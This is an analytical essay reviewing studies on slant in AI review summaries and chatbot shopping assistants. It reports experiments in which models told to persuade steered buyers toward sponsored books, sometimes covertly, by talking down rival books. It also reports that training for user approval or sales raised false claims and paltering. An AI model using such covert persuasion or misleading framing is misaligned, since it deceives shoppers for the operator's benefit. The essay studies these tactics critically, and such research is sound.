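Timing is a bigger problem. Zhai and Ching chose their products from search results in September 2025, two years after the launch, and used RateBud's grades for those products. A seller who started buying reviews in late 2023 could have had a low grade by then, and would also have sold more, because fake reviews increase sales with or without a summary. Sellers who bought reviews without success may have dropped out of the search results. However, the paper finds no significant difference in trend during the six months before the launch and a clear break afterwards, as we would expect if the summaries had an effect.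 But the summaries arrived for all these products at about the same time, so there is no comparison group of similar products without them.

This working paper relies on proxy measures throughout. The mechanism is convincing because it follows from how Amazon selects keywords. The effect on the tone of summaries is small but reasonably well supported. The effect on sales is the least certain of the three claims.

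### Smelly tennis balls

The first complaints about Amazon's summaries came from sellers, who said the summaries were too negative. Bloomberg reported some evidence for this in December 2023, in a story that The Star ran as *Amazon sellers say misleading AI product reviews threaten sales*.

A sleeve of Penn tennis balls averaged 4.7 stars from more than 4,300 ratings, but its summary mentioned that some reviewers were disappointed with the smell. Seven reviewers had complained about it. One of the three sentences in the summary for the board game *Brass: Birmingham* was about mixed opinions on ease of use, though the reporters could find only four reviews that might count as critical of it. The summary for a pack of mason jars with more than 3,000 ratings included a sentence about rusting lids, based on 16 complaints.

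These summaries are also selectively framed, but against the product, because they make shoppers think a problem is much more common than it is. One consultant had a client with 1,400 ratings of four or five stars whose summary said that some buyers found the item to be of poor quality, even though critical feedback made up less than 2% of the ratings. Sellers were especially worried because the summaries had arrived just before the Christmas shopping season, and they had no good way to dispute them.

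The same article also describes a summary that favoured the product. More than 900 buyers of a backpack, about 4% of its 21,315 ratings, complained about its cheap straps, but Amazon's summary left this out. The tennis ball summary included the complaint about smell, although the seven people who made it were less than 0.2% of that product's ratings. Bloomberg's reporters looked at dozens of summaries and concluded that the system was inconsistent, which seems a better description than a slant in either direction.

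Amazon replied that the summaries were helping customers and increasing sales for sellers, and that it had heard very few concerns. Higher sales don't show that the summaries were fair, since flattering summaries might also raise sales.

The examples are three years old, and Amazon's system has probably changed. The smell of the tennis balls came up far less often than the least-mentioned keyword typically did in Zhai and Ching's data from September 2025. If Amazon has become stricter about including rare complaints, sellers would be pleased, but a summary would also be less likely to mention five overheating plugs.

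More recent checks, such as the Which? investigation of Tripadvisor, have mostly found that summaries omit complaints rather than exaggerate them. PhocusWire gives two exceptions. A Google summary of the Waldorf Astoria in New York combines praise for the rooms with the warning that "service can be inconsistent", and a GetYourGuide summary of an evening kayaking tour in Croatia mentions that some people found it long and tiring.

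Which examples get reported also depends on who is looking. Sellers have good reason to tell a journalist about a summary that is unfairly harsh on their product, and to keep quiet about one that is unfairly kind. Consumer organisations look for warnings that a summary left out. Both can find real examples, but neither can say how common they are.

### What guests thought afterwards

Another way to look for a slant is to see whether customers end up disappointed. If a summary oversells a hotel, guests should arrive expecting too much and rate it lower. Two studies of hotels tested this and got opposite results.

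Gao, Zhang and Li compared ratings of the same hotels on Tripadvisor and Expedia before and after Tripadvisor introduced its summaries. Ratings on Tripadvisor rose relative to those on Expedia and became less spread out. The researchers take this as a sign that the summaries helped people choose hotels that suited them. The results are also evidence against the idea that Tripadvisor's summaries badly oversell most hotels.

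The other study looked at Ctrip, a Chinese travel site that introduced summaries in different cities at different times, so the researchers could compare hotels that already had summaries with those that didn't yet. After the summaries appeared, ratings fell and became more spread out, according to Nordqvist (2026), in *AI hotel review summaries may make booking easier but leave guests less*. In a separate experiment, people who read positively slanted summaries expected more from their trip, which would explain the lower ratings.

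Both studies assume that the same kinds of guests write reviews before and after the change. Nordqvist also describes research on Tripadvisor's hotels in Singapore, where the number of new reviews fell by an estimated 27.5% after the site introduced summaries, with a larger drop among favourable reviews. If contented guests stop writing because the summary already covers what they would have written, average ratings will fall even though guests are no more disappointed than before. That could explain some of the decline on Ctrip, but it makes the rise that Gao and colleagues found on Tripadvisor harder to explain.

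### Which way, and by how much?

By one measure in Zhai and Ching's tables, Amazon's summaries make the average product look slightly worse than its ratings do, which seems to contradict Quan and Shen. The regression implies that the summary reads about a quarter of a star below the average rating for a typical product from an outside seller, and about 0.3 stars below for one sold by Amazon.

The shortfall doesn't show that Amazon undersells its products. GPT-4.1 may give measured prose a lower rating than happy buyers give the product, and the average rating includes people who left stars without writing a review. When Zhai and Ching used their second model on the same summaries, the shortfall grew from a quarter of a star to almost 0.9, so the increase came entirely from the change of model.

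VADER has the same problem in reverse, because it gives a higher score to a text that covers several good points. Neither study can therefore show whether the average summary is more positive than its reviews. Comparisons between products are more reliable, because any measurement bias affects both products. Zhai and Ching's tenth of a star, though small, is therefore better established than Quan and Shen's 0.23.

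The size of the slant on Tripadvisor is therefore unknown, though it probably favours some poor hotels. On Amazon, there is decent evidence of a small advantage for products with suspicious reviews, but no good evidence that summaries favour products in general. A more direct test would take a random sample of products and count complaints, as Bloomberg's reporters did for the tennis balls and the backpack, instead of using sentiment scores. It would then check whether a complaint made by 4% of buyers is less likely to appear in the summary than a compliment made by 4%.

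## How can a summariser be used to sell?

The slants researchers have found on Amazon and Tripadvisor may all be accidental. But a company that profits when people buy could also slant a summary on purpose, or train its model in a way that produces a slant nobody asked for. Experiments show that language models can write slanted text about products in both situations. They don't show that any particular shop or chatbot company is doing either.

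### Where commercial interest gets in

Suppose a shop earns twice as much on the kettle with five reports of an overheating plug as on any other kettle it stocks. The simplest way to favour that kettle is to change the operator's instructions, which don't need to mention complaints at all. If the operator asks for a short text that makes the kettle appealing, the model will probably leave out the reports without being told to.

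The shop could also keep its instructions neutral and change the sources. It could add the manufacturer's description, which is unlikely to mention the plug, or drop older reviews, with the cutoff set just after a bad year. Amazon has launched an advertising format that lets brands give its AI information about their products, according to Sostav.ru's *Amazon запускает новый рекламный формат* (2026). Information from brands can be useful for facts such as a kettle's wattage, but not for complaints.

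A shop could also train the model by rewarding summaries that lead to a sale, or that shoppers rate as helpful, and the model would learn whatever wording earned the reward. Sellers can also influence a summary without the operator's help, by writing product descriptions with the model in mind or by buying fake reviews.

### Who has a motive?

Shops have always had a reason to push their most profitable products, but also a reason not to overdo it, because disappointed customers may return what they bought. Chatbot companies have less experience with these competing incentives.

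OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT on 9 February 2026, for American adults using the free version or the low-cost Go plan. By the end of August, advertising revenue was running at $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). The number of advertisers grew from 20,000 in late August to more than 100,000 in October (The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*). By then, the adverts were available in 89 countries, and more than 1.2 billion people were using ChatGPT each week (OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*).

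ChatGPT's advertising revenue reached an annualised rate of $3 billion after Cyber Monday, though EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) cautions that this may be a holiday peak. OpenAI expects total revenue of about $35 billion for 2026, so adverts are still a small part of its business.

In *การทดสอบโฆษณาใน ChatGPT* (2026), the Thai edition of its announcement, OpenAI promises that "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you" and says that it labels adverts and separates them from the answer. Osmundson (2026) reports in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* that a language model helps to choose the adverts by interpreting what the user is looking for over several turns of the conversation, and that the system then runs an auction among advertisers. If OpenAI keeps this promise, an advertiser can pay to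 appear below the answer but not to change its wording.

Amazon sells adverts too, and in June 2026 it began putting conversational prompts into display adverts on other websites (MediaPost, *Amazon Drives Conversations Through AI Ads Across Open Web*, 2026). In November it started letting invited customers order from its shopping assistant by text message, but didn't say whether the replies would contain adverts (Rijo, *Amazon's Alexa for Shopping takes orders by text, invite-only for now*, 2026). According to Constantin, it has also blocked a rival assistant, Meta's Muse, which makes it more likely that people who shop on Amazon with an assistant will use Amazon's own.

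Both companies now take money from brands whose products their models describe, but none of this is evidence that either company slants its answers or summaries.

### A bookshop with secret sponsors

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested what happens when an operator does tell a model to sell. They recruited 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books and asked each of them to choose one from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. Participants believed they would receive the book. (They ended up with its price in cash, because of a logistical problem that the researchers discovered only after collecting the data.)

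The software secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so on average they were no better than the others and no closer to what the participant had asked for. Someone who ignored all promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

One group used an ordinary search engine that put the sponsored books at the top of each page. Everyone else talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models of the time: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, or the Chinese models Qwen3 235b and DeepSeek v3.2. Each catalogue search gave the chatbot five books, one of them sponsored. In the mildest of four versions, the chatbot showed the sponsored book first but described every book neutrally. In the other three, it had instructions to steer people towards the sponsored books.

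| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books on top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books shown first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Switching from search to chat made little difference, and the gap between the first two rows could be due to chance. Instructing the model to persuade added another 34 points. The five models did not differ significantly, so an operator who wanted to persuade users this way could have used any of them.

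After choosing a book, participants said whether they had noticed any bias or steering and, if so, which books they thought the system had favoured. The detection score is the share of those books that were sponsored, or zero for anyone who noticed nothing. With plain persuasion, 22.3% of people noticed something, and the books they named were sponsored 80.1% of the time, which gives the 17.9% in the table. The score is low mainly because most people didn't notice any steering.

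Even with a warning at the start and labels on the screen, the score was only 35.1%. This probably understates how many people saw the labels, because the question was about bias, and someone who saw a "Sponsored" tag and thought it fair would have answered no.

### Did the labels and the hiding work?

The labels may have helped a little. The share of people choosing a sponsored book was 5.7 points lower with labels, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers planned their sample to detect a difference of about ten points, and their standard errors are compatible with anything from a drop of 12 points to a rise of one. They also ran the unlabelled version in January and the labelled one in February, so the two groups came from separate rounds of recruitment. Even a drop of 12 points would leave nearly half of the participants choosing a sponsored book, more than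 twice the rate for the search engine.

Hiding the persuasion made it weaker. Without the instruction to hide it, people chose sponsored books 41 percentage points more often than chance would predict. With the instruction, the difference was 21 points. An operator who wanted to stay unnoticed would therefore lose about half of the effect, but would still double the number of people choosing the products it favoured.

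In March 2026, OpenAI reported that its adverts had not affected its measures of consumer trust. That is reassuring about labelled adverts kept separate from the answer. It would be much weaker evidence that the answers themselves are not slanted, because people may keep trusting answers whose slant they don't notice. When Salvi and colleagues' chatbots tried to persuade people without labelling the attempt, more than three quarters noticed nothing to distrust.

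### Talking down the other books

Salvi and colleagues sorted the chatbots' behaviour into eleven tactics, six that make a book sound more appealing and five that make it sound less so. Three language models labelled the book descriptions in 1,207 conversations, and a tactic counted only if all three found it. The labels agreed well with those of two human coders, though less well for flat descriptions, since judging flatness is partly a matter of taste.

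The chatbots used superlatives or emotional language for nearly every sponsored book, 96 percentage points more often than for other books. They were also 65 points more likely to explain why a sponsored book suited the particular reader, and 43 points more likely to credit it with acclaim that couldn't be confirmed from the catalogue. Outright false claims were rare, and their rate differed by only three points between sponsored and other books.

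The chatbots attached caveats or warnings to unsponsored books 55 percentage points more often than to sponsored ones, and described the unsponsored books flatly 42 points more often. A chatbot might describe a sponsored thriller as a gripping story that is perfect for someone who loved the last book they mentioned, and its unsponsored rival as "a mystery set in Boston". Descriptions of sponsored books were also 67 words longer on average.

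A flat description such as "a mystery set in Boston" would be very hard to police, because it is true and isn't negative. The reader learns the genre and the setting, then moves on to the book that sounds exciting.

To see which tactics went with sponsored choices, the researchers fitted a regression to the conversations in which the chatbot was persuading. In simplified notation, it looks like this:

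$$c_i = a_{g(i)} + b_1 d_{1,i} + b_2 d_{2,i} + \dots + b_{11} d_{11,i} + e_i$$

Here *c<sub>i</sub>* is one if participant *i* chose a sponsored book and zero otherwise. *d<sub>k,i</sub>* measures how one-sidedly the chatbot used tactic *k* in participant *i*'s conversation. It ranges from zero, if the chatbot treated all the books alike, to one, if it used the tactic entirely in favour of the sponsored ones. The coefficient *b<sub>k</sub>* is the change in the chance of a sponsored choice associated with that tactic. The baseline *a<sub>g(i)</sub>* differs for each combination of model and experiment version, and *e<sub>i</sub>* is the unexplained remainder.

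Caveats about rival books had the largest coefficient. Moving from even-handed to completely one-sided use was associated with a 20.9-point rise in the chance of a sponsored choice. Flat descriptions came next at 18.9 points, followed by personal recommendations at 11.8. The researchers conclude that the models persuade more by diminishing the alternatives than by praising the sponsored books.

That conclusion goes further than the data allow, because the researchers assigned the instructions at random but not the tactics. For example, a reader might ask for something short and funny when the sponsored book is the only one of the five that is both. An honest bookseller would warn that the other four are long or sad, but the reader would take the sponsored book even without the warning. In the data, the warning would appear to have persuaded the reader. The researchers acknowledge that, for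 this sort of reason, the coefficients aren't causal.

The regression may also underestimate the effect of praise. Almost every sponsored book got superlatives, so there were hardly any conversations without them to compare with.

The hidden version offers some indirect support for the researchers' view. When the chatbots had to conceal their purpose, the gap in flat descriptions shrank from 42 points to eight and the gap in caveats from 55 to 38, and fewer people chose sponsored books. But the gap in personal recommendations also fell by half, so we can't tell which change led fewer people to choose them. A better test would add and remove caveats at random and keep everything else the same.

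### From book chats to product summaries

The 61.2% comes from conversations about books, so it shouldn't be applied to review summaries such as Amazon's "Customers say" box. A chatbot can ask what someone enjoys and tailor its pitch to the answer, while a review summary is usually the same for everyone. Choosing a novel is also mostly a matter of taste, and the participants weren't spending their own money. The researchers list the simplified setting and single product type among the study's limitations.

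A summariser can use caveats and flat descriptions to steer shoppers even without a conversation. A shop that summarises the reviews of every kettle it sells could write warmly about the one with the best profit margin and dully about the rest. Each summary would be supported by its reviews, and none would look suspicious on its own. Shoppers could only find the slant by comparing several kettles' summaries with their reviews, and the summaries are supposed to save them from reading those reviews.

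### Isn't this just advertising?

A defender of these chatbots could say that shops also steer people towards certain products. Bookshops put some titles in the window and others on a bottom shelf, and staff recommend the books they have been asked to. The participants also seemed content with their choices. They could keep the book they had chosen or take a $1 bonus instead, and between 30.3% and 38.7% of each group kept the book, with no significant differences between the five groups. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbots had really convinced people, not just got them to comply.

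The test is less reassuring than it sounds. About two thirds of the participants took the dollar, although the average book in the catalogue cost $7.40. Keeping a book shows only that the participant thought it was worth more than a dollar to them. If the chatbot steered a reader from a book they would have valued at $5 to one they valued at $2, they would still have kept the second book. Participants also decided before reading the books, so their choices partly reflected how attractive the chatbot had made the books sound.

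The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and let people choose again. The share keeping their book fell by about five percentage points in each of the three persuasion groups, by 3.2 points in the group whose chatbot only showed sponsored books first, and by a non-significant 1.2 points in the search group. The researchers describe these falls as modest, but only about a third of people had kept their book initially, so a five-point fall means that roughly one in seven of them changed their minds.

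Some of those people may have been reacting to the explanation's description of the experiment as a study of manipulation. The group with labels had known all along which books were sponsored, yet their share fell just as much. Either the labels left out what they later cared about, or the word "manipulation" would have put anyone off.

The comparison with advertising also depends on how a text is presented. Most people allow for a manufacturer's praise of its own kettle. A box that begins "Customers say" is presented as a report of what other buyers think, so a reader has no reason to make that allowance. The comparison is a fairly good defence of a chatbot that openly promotes one novel to someone who would have enjoyed several, but not of a review summary that leaves out an overheating plug because the kettle is profitable.

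### Training for approval

In the bookshop experiment, the operator told the models to sell. A model can also learn to mislead from training that never mentions selling.

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method that makes a model more likely to give the kind of answer people rate highly. The title comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used "bullshit" for statements people make without caring whether they are true.

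Their main experiment had 3,600 scenarios in a virtual marketplace. In each, a shopper wants a product with a certain feature, for example a cheap kettle that switches itself off. The shopper can see only the prices of three options, while the assistant also has a table of their features. The researchers varied the cheapest option's entry in the table, listing the feature as present in a third of the scenarios, listing it as absent in a third, and leaving it blank in a third.

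They then compared a small model, Llama-3-8b, before and after it had trained for user satisfaction. Here is how often it told the shopper that the cheapest product had the feature:

| What the table showed | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The training seems to have changed what the model claimed more than what it could work out from the table. The researchers estimated the model's beliefs from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers. Their *Bullshit Index* is one minus the strength of the correlation between those beliefs and the model's claims, so zero means the claims follow the beliefs perfectly and one means they are unrelated. The index rose by about 0.29 after training.

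The claims in the table are false, so a fact-checker could catch them. Liang and colleagues also measured *paltering*, misleading people with statements that are literally true. One of their examples mentions a fund's strong past returns but omits its high risk, which is selective framing. In the marketplace, paltering rose by 57.8% after training, the largest increase of the four kinds of misleading language they tracked.

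They also used a regression to estimate how much each kind of language reduced the quality of the shopper's final choice. Before training, paltering was associated with a fall of 0.49 on their scale, about the same as the 0.58 for claims made without evidence. After training, the figures were 0.89 for paltering and 0.53 for unsupported claims. If those estimates are right, checking every statement against a source would remove the unsupported claims but leave the paltering, which was the more harmful of the two after training.

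There are good reasons to be cautious about these results. OpenAI's o3-mini, another language model, classified the responses as paltering or not. It matched the majority of human judges 70% to 90% of the time, depending on the category, but the humans barely agreed with one another. The regression is correlational, like the one for the book tactics. The two models trained for satisfaction, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, are small and old, and companies now train leading models on much more than instant ratings.

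Many websites ask readers whether a text was helpful. In a shop, however, readers give these instant ratings before they have used the product. Someone who has just read a cheerful summary of our kettle might well click "yes", because they won't find out about the plug until they boil some water.

Liang and colleagues also tested other models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a conflict of interest. The prompt described an assistant that served both a user who wanted honest advice and an institution with corporate interests. All four kinds of misleading language became more common. Paltering by GPT-4o-mini rose by 9.7%, and unsupported claims by Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose by 26.7%. These models date from 2024, but the finding matters for operators because most of them have the same conflict of interest. An instruction that mentions the company's interests may be enough to change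 the text, even if it doesn't ask for anything misleading.

### Training for sales

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to sell products. The models wrote sales pitches from the Amazon descriptions of 1,024 electronic products, with instructions to stay truthful. Each model wrote two pitches per product, and 20 customers simulated by GPT-4o-mini chose between them. One training method had the model imitate the winning pitches. The other also had it predict the customers' comments on both pitches.

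The researchers then compared each trained model with its untrained version on 1,024 new products. They also used GPT-4o to check the pitches for *misrepresentation*, meaning claims that departed from the product description.

| Model and training | Contests won against untrained version | Misrepresentation before | Misrepresentation after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, winning pitches | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% |
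| Qwen, pitches and comments | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Llama, winning pitches | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Llama, pitches and comments | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |

The abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. Llama's sales rose by 6.3 points when it learned from winning pitches alone, and its misrepresentation rose by 5.7%. The method that added comments increased sales by 5.9 points and misrepresentation by 14.0%.

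The 14 per cent rise is also small in absolute terms, from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more pitches in every thousand. If the researchers checked one pitch per product, GPT-4o flagged about 23 before training and 27 after, a difference that could easily be luck. They repeated the check three times and got consistent results, but this tests whether GPT-4o gives steady verdicts, not whether another thousand products would show the same rise. The Qwen model became somewhat less accurate while gaining almost nothing in sales, so its results show little sign of a trade-off.

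The evidence for a gain in persuasiveness is stronger. When people compared pitches from the trained and untrained Llama models, they preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), a result very unlikely to be due to chance.

The check for misrepresentation would also miss most selective framing. In one example, the untrained model's pitch omits a watch case's material. After training on winning pitches, the model adds "high-quality materials", and after training with the other method, it describes soft silicone, which isn't in the product description. El and Zou call the "high-quality materials" version a grey area. A pitch that described the case accurately but left out its main weakness would pass the check. The study therefore shows that training for sales can make a model's text sell better, but not how much of the improvement comes from leaving things out.

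A shop doesn't need to train a model to get a similar result. It could show half its visitors one summary and half another, keep whichever sells more kettles, and repeat. A summary that mentions the plug would presumably be dropped after the first test, without any employee deciding to hide that information.

### Writing for the model

Sellers can also influence these models through the wording of their product descriptions. *Bias Beware* (Filandrianos, Dimitriou and colleagues, 2025) tested how often language models recommended products after their descriptions were reworded using well-known sales techniques. Appeals to popularity consistently made the models more likely to recommend a product, while scarcity and exclusivity, which human salespeople often rely on, made them less likely to. A seller would therefore have to experiment to find out what works, but the wording can look ordinary,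 which makes it hard for an operator to filter out.

Whether this hurts buyers may depend on the operator. Affonso (2026), in *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, simulated a marketplace with six sellers, a platform that ranked their products, and an AI shopping agent. The sellers learned how heavily to optimise their descriptions, and the platform learned how much weight to give payments when ranking. Affonso measured buyers' welfare as the quality of the chosen product minus its price.

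Buyers were 9.6% better off than in a fair market when only the sellers learned, 27.0% worse off when only the platform learned, and 37.1% worse off when both did. In further runs with a fixed ranking rule, the sellers' tricks harmed buyers only if the platform ranked entirely by payment.

This result depends on how Affonso built the simulation. The makers of better products had higher profit margins, so they could put more effort into their descriptions, and a heavily optimised description often indicated a good product. In a real shop, the seller of a bad kettle may have the most reason to work on the wording. The shopping agent was also a formula with biases taken from earlier studies, not a real language model, so the sharp threshold may not exist outside the simulation.

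## How much do slanted summaries change what people buy, and do labels help?

People say they are much more likely to buy a product when a summary has turned a poor or lukewarm review into a favourable one. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, 70 people read either original reviews or model-written summaries of reviews for products such as headsets, headlamps and radios. They said they would buy the product in 52% of cases after reading the original review and in 84% after reading the summary. They also said they would pay 4.5% more after reading the summary.

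Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* gives the unrounded figures as 83.7% and 52.3%, a difference of 31.4 percentage points. In relative terms, people who read AI summaries were 60% more likely to say yes to buying. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* and the paper's abstract both describe customers as "32% more likely" to buy, but 32 is the difference in percentage points between the rounded figures.

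The researchers chose extreme cases, in which the model had made a neutral or negative review sound positive, so none of these numbers estimates the effect of an average summary. In the paper's first version, Alessa and colleagues found that each of four models did this to only about 4% of Amazon reviews. If those summaries raised the share of buyers by 31 percentage points and all the others had no effect, the average effect would be a little over one point. Even that may be too high, because the models more often made positive reviews sound neutral, which presumably puts some buyers off.

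The test also had no group that read faithful summaries. Summaries are usually shorter and tidier than reviews, so some of the increase could come from summarising itself. Participants also only stated whether they intended to buy, with no money at stake. More than half of the answers were "yes" even after a neutral or negative review, which suggests that participants said yes readily.

The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, though. The published test statistic implies roughly 690 answers, or about ten per person, and the test treats them as independent. But the gap is wide enough that it would probably still be statistically significant even if each person's answers were counted as one.

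### Bad news moves people more than good news

*First Impressions*, a September 2026 experiment by Wang and colleagues, isolates tone better. The researchers took Amazon's summaries of a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags, and wrote a positive and a negative version of each by reversing the judgements. For example, they changed a "fast" autofocus to "slow", but kept the topics and sentence structure the same.

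The participants, 278 American adults, imagined buying each product for a friend. They rated how likely they were to buy it on a five-point scale, first after reading the seller's description and then again after reading the summary and after reading four customer reviews. Half the design put the summary before the reviews and half put it after. Adding up the coefficients in the researchers' regression gives the change in rating that each summary caused, for someone with an average rating beforehand:

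| When people read the summary | Positive summary | Negative summary |
|---|---|---|
| Before the reviews | +0.30 | −1.35 |
| After the reviews | +0.21 | −0.56 |

A negative summary that came first lowered the rating more than four times as much as a positive one raised it. This suggests that an operator who wants to sell gains more by keeping bad news out of a summary than by adding praise. Part of the imbalance may be a ceiling effect, because people who already liked the seller's description could not raise their ratings much. The negative summaries were also negative about everything, while a real summary usually leaves out one or two complaints.

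When the summary and the reviews disagreed, people sided more with the reviews, and the reviews had about the same influence whether they came first or second. Someone who reads a flattering summary and then several critical reviews will therefore correct much of the first impression. But participants had to read the reviews in this experiment, and real shoppers don't. Wang, Tong and Dong (2025), in *When Generative Artificial Intelligence Meets Human Reviews*, ran a field experiment on the travel site Trip.com, where summaries led users to read fewer detailed reviews and look at more hotels instead. Purchase rates rose too. (More encouragingly, these users preferred summaries that were objective and concise, so slant may not always pay.)

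Participants in the *First Impressions* experiment consistently rated the reviews as more helpful than the summary and often underestimated how much the summary had influenced them. Shoppers' own reports are therefore a poor measure of how much a summary swayed them.

### Selling cars with and without the weaknesses

In *When AI Disclosure Backfires*, Choi, Ghose and colleagues worked with a large car-selling site in Asia, where the average price was about $62,000, to measure what users did. They randomly assigned 152,634 users to seven groups between November 2024 and August 2025.

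One of the seven groups saw no summary. The other six saw either a balanced summary, which listed strengths and weaknesses separately, or a selectively framed one, which listed only the strengths. One balanced summary listed a car's spacious interior and comfortable ride as strengths, and its high purchase and maintenance costs and the difficulty of parking it in cities as weaknesses. Each kind of summary came with the label "AI-Generated", the label "Human Editor-Generated" or no label.

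In the table below, a "view" means one user looking at one car.

| Summary | Label | Views leading to a dealer appointment | Coefficient | Cars sold | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 2.49% | – | 60 | – |
| Balanced | None | 2.51% | 0 (baseline) | 70 | 0 (baseline) |
| Balanced | Human | 2.41% | −0.019 | 97 | 0.085 |
| Balanced | AI | 2.97% | 0.089 | 38 | −0.204 |
| Positive only | None | 2.70% | 0.041 | 85 | 0.040 |
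| Positive only | Human | 2.70% | 0.031 | 110 | 0.129 |
| Positive only | AI | 2.47% | −0.007 | 87 | 0.057 |

The seven groups were similar in size, at 21,000 to 23,000 users each, so it is fair to compare the numbers of cars sold.

The cleanest test of selective framing compares the two unlabelled summaries, and it is also the closest thing to a real-world estimate of how slant affects purchases. Leaving out the weaknesses raised appointments by a small but statistically significant amount. Sales rose from 70 cars to 85, about a fifth, but with so few sales the true effect could be anything from a small decrease to an increase of two thirds.

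### What the coefficients mean

The coefficients come from a probit model, which gives each view a score and converts the score into a probability:

$$P(\text{purchase}) = \Phi\left(a + b_{\text{group}} + \text{controls}\right)$$

Here Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below the score. The constant *a* is the same for everyone, and the controls include the car's price, brand and ratings, and the user's earlier browsing. The coefficient *b* is zero for the unlabelled balanced summary, so each other value of *b* compares a group with the one that saw that summary. The model leaves out the group that saw no summary.

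Adding the words "AI-Generated" to a balanced summary roughly halved sales, from about 0.10% of views in the baseline group to 0.05%. The coefficient of −0.204 is a change in a score rather than a percentage change in sales. It lowers the score from −3.09, which corresponds to 0.10% of views, to −3.29, which corresponds to 0.05%. The same label raised appointments from 2.5% of views to about 3.1%, based on a coefficient of 0.089. The raw figure in the table is a little lower because it doesn't adjust for the controls. Both effects are statistically significant.

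The positive-only summary with an AI label did not differ significantly from the baseline on either measure, but this comparison changes both the label and the content. The fifth and seventh rows of the table compare positive-only summaries without and with the label. With the label, appointments fell from 2.70% to 2.47%, and sales went from 85 cars to 87.

Sales were only two cars higher with an AI-labelled positive-only summary than with an unlabelled one, which is no evidence for Choi and colleagues' claim that the label boosts purchases when a summary is positive-only. Sales with the labelled positive-only summary do look high compared with the 60 cars sold without any summary, or the 38 sold with a labelled balanced one, but neither comparison isolates the effect of the label.

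### Why would the label put buyers off?

Choi and colleagues argue that people find both the strengths and the weaknesses in an AI summary more believable because they assume the AI has read a huge number of reviews. The strengths persuade people to visit a dealer, but the weaknesses matter more when they decide whether to spend $62,000, because people mind a loss more than they value a gain of the same size.

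Two results fit this explanation. The label's effects in both directions were stronger for cars with higher ratings and for cars with more reviews, where it is most plausible that a machine read them all. The label also hardly changed sales when the summary was positive-only, whereas a general distrust of AI should have lowered them. But the experiment recorded clicks and purchases, not buyers' beliefs, so the explanation remains a reasonable guess.

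Holtz, who discussed the study at the same conference as Quan and Shen's, pointed out that with so many groups, some comparisons will look significant by chance. Holtz also thought the "paradox" of more appointments and fewer sales might occur in only a couple of the groups. The fall in sales remains significant after a standard correction for all ten comparisons in the table, but that result could weaken if the analysis also accounted for many users looking at the same cars, as Holtz suggested. The estimate is based on 38 sales against 70, which is compatible with a fall of between about 20% and 65%.

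The group sizes are also odd. An even split would put about 21,800 users in each group, and chance would rarely move a group by more than 400. The group with the labelled balanced summary had 22,571 users, and the group without a summary had 21,153. The site may have meant the groups to be unequal, but in online experiments a mismatch like this is a common sign that something has interfered with the random assignment. Here it affects the group with the most surprising result. An extra 770 users could not halve sales by themselves, so the mismatch matters mainly if the groups also contained different kinds of people.

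The study's title says that disclosure "backfires", and it did for the site, because sales fell. But a buyer who decides against a car after learning that it is expensive to maintain may be better off.

### What a labelling duty could reward

Choi and colleagues recommend that regulators give sites some flexibility in how they disclose AI use. The sales figures in their study also suggest a different problem, which they did not test.

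Without a label, leaving out the weaknesses raises sales from 70 cars to 85, a difference that may be due to chance. With a compulsory AI label, it raises sales from 38 cars to 87. A law that required the label but didn't regulate the content would therefore give an operator that cares only about sales a much stronger reason to leave the weaknesses out, and the operator would still comply with the law.

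The result could differ for cheap products. Most people think less carefully about buying a $20 kettle than a car, so an AI label on the kettle's summary might do nothing. The result needs repeating on an ordinary shopping site before anyone bases policy on it, but it is a good reason to test a labelling rule together with a rule about content.

Positive-only summaries labeled "Human Editor-Generated" sold 110 cars, the most of any group and significantly more than the baseline. This result also gives operators an incentive to leave out weaknesses and credit a human editor.

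### Labels tell readers about the author

An "AI-generated" label is a poor safeguard against selective framing because it only describes who wrote the text. A shopper who sees it on the selectively framed kettle summary learns that a machine wrote the words but nothing about the plug. The representative summary would carry the same label, so the label can't help anyone tell the two apart.

Research on other kinds of content suggests that labels mostly make people slightly more suspicious of all labelled content. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) describes 13 experiments, with more than 3,000 participants in total, in which disclosing the use of AI lowered trust. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that people saw labelled content as less accurate, but that the label had few other effects.

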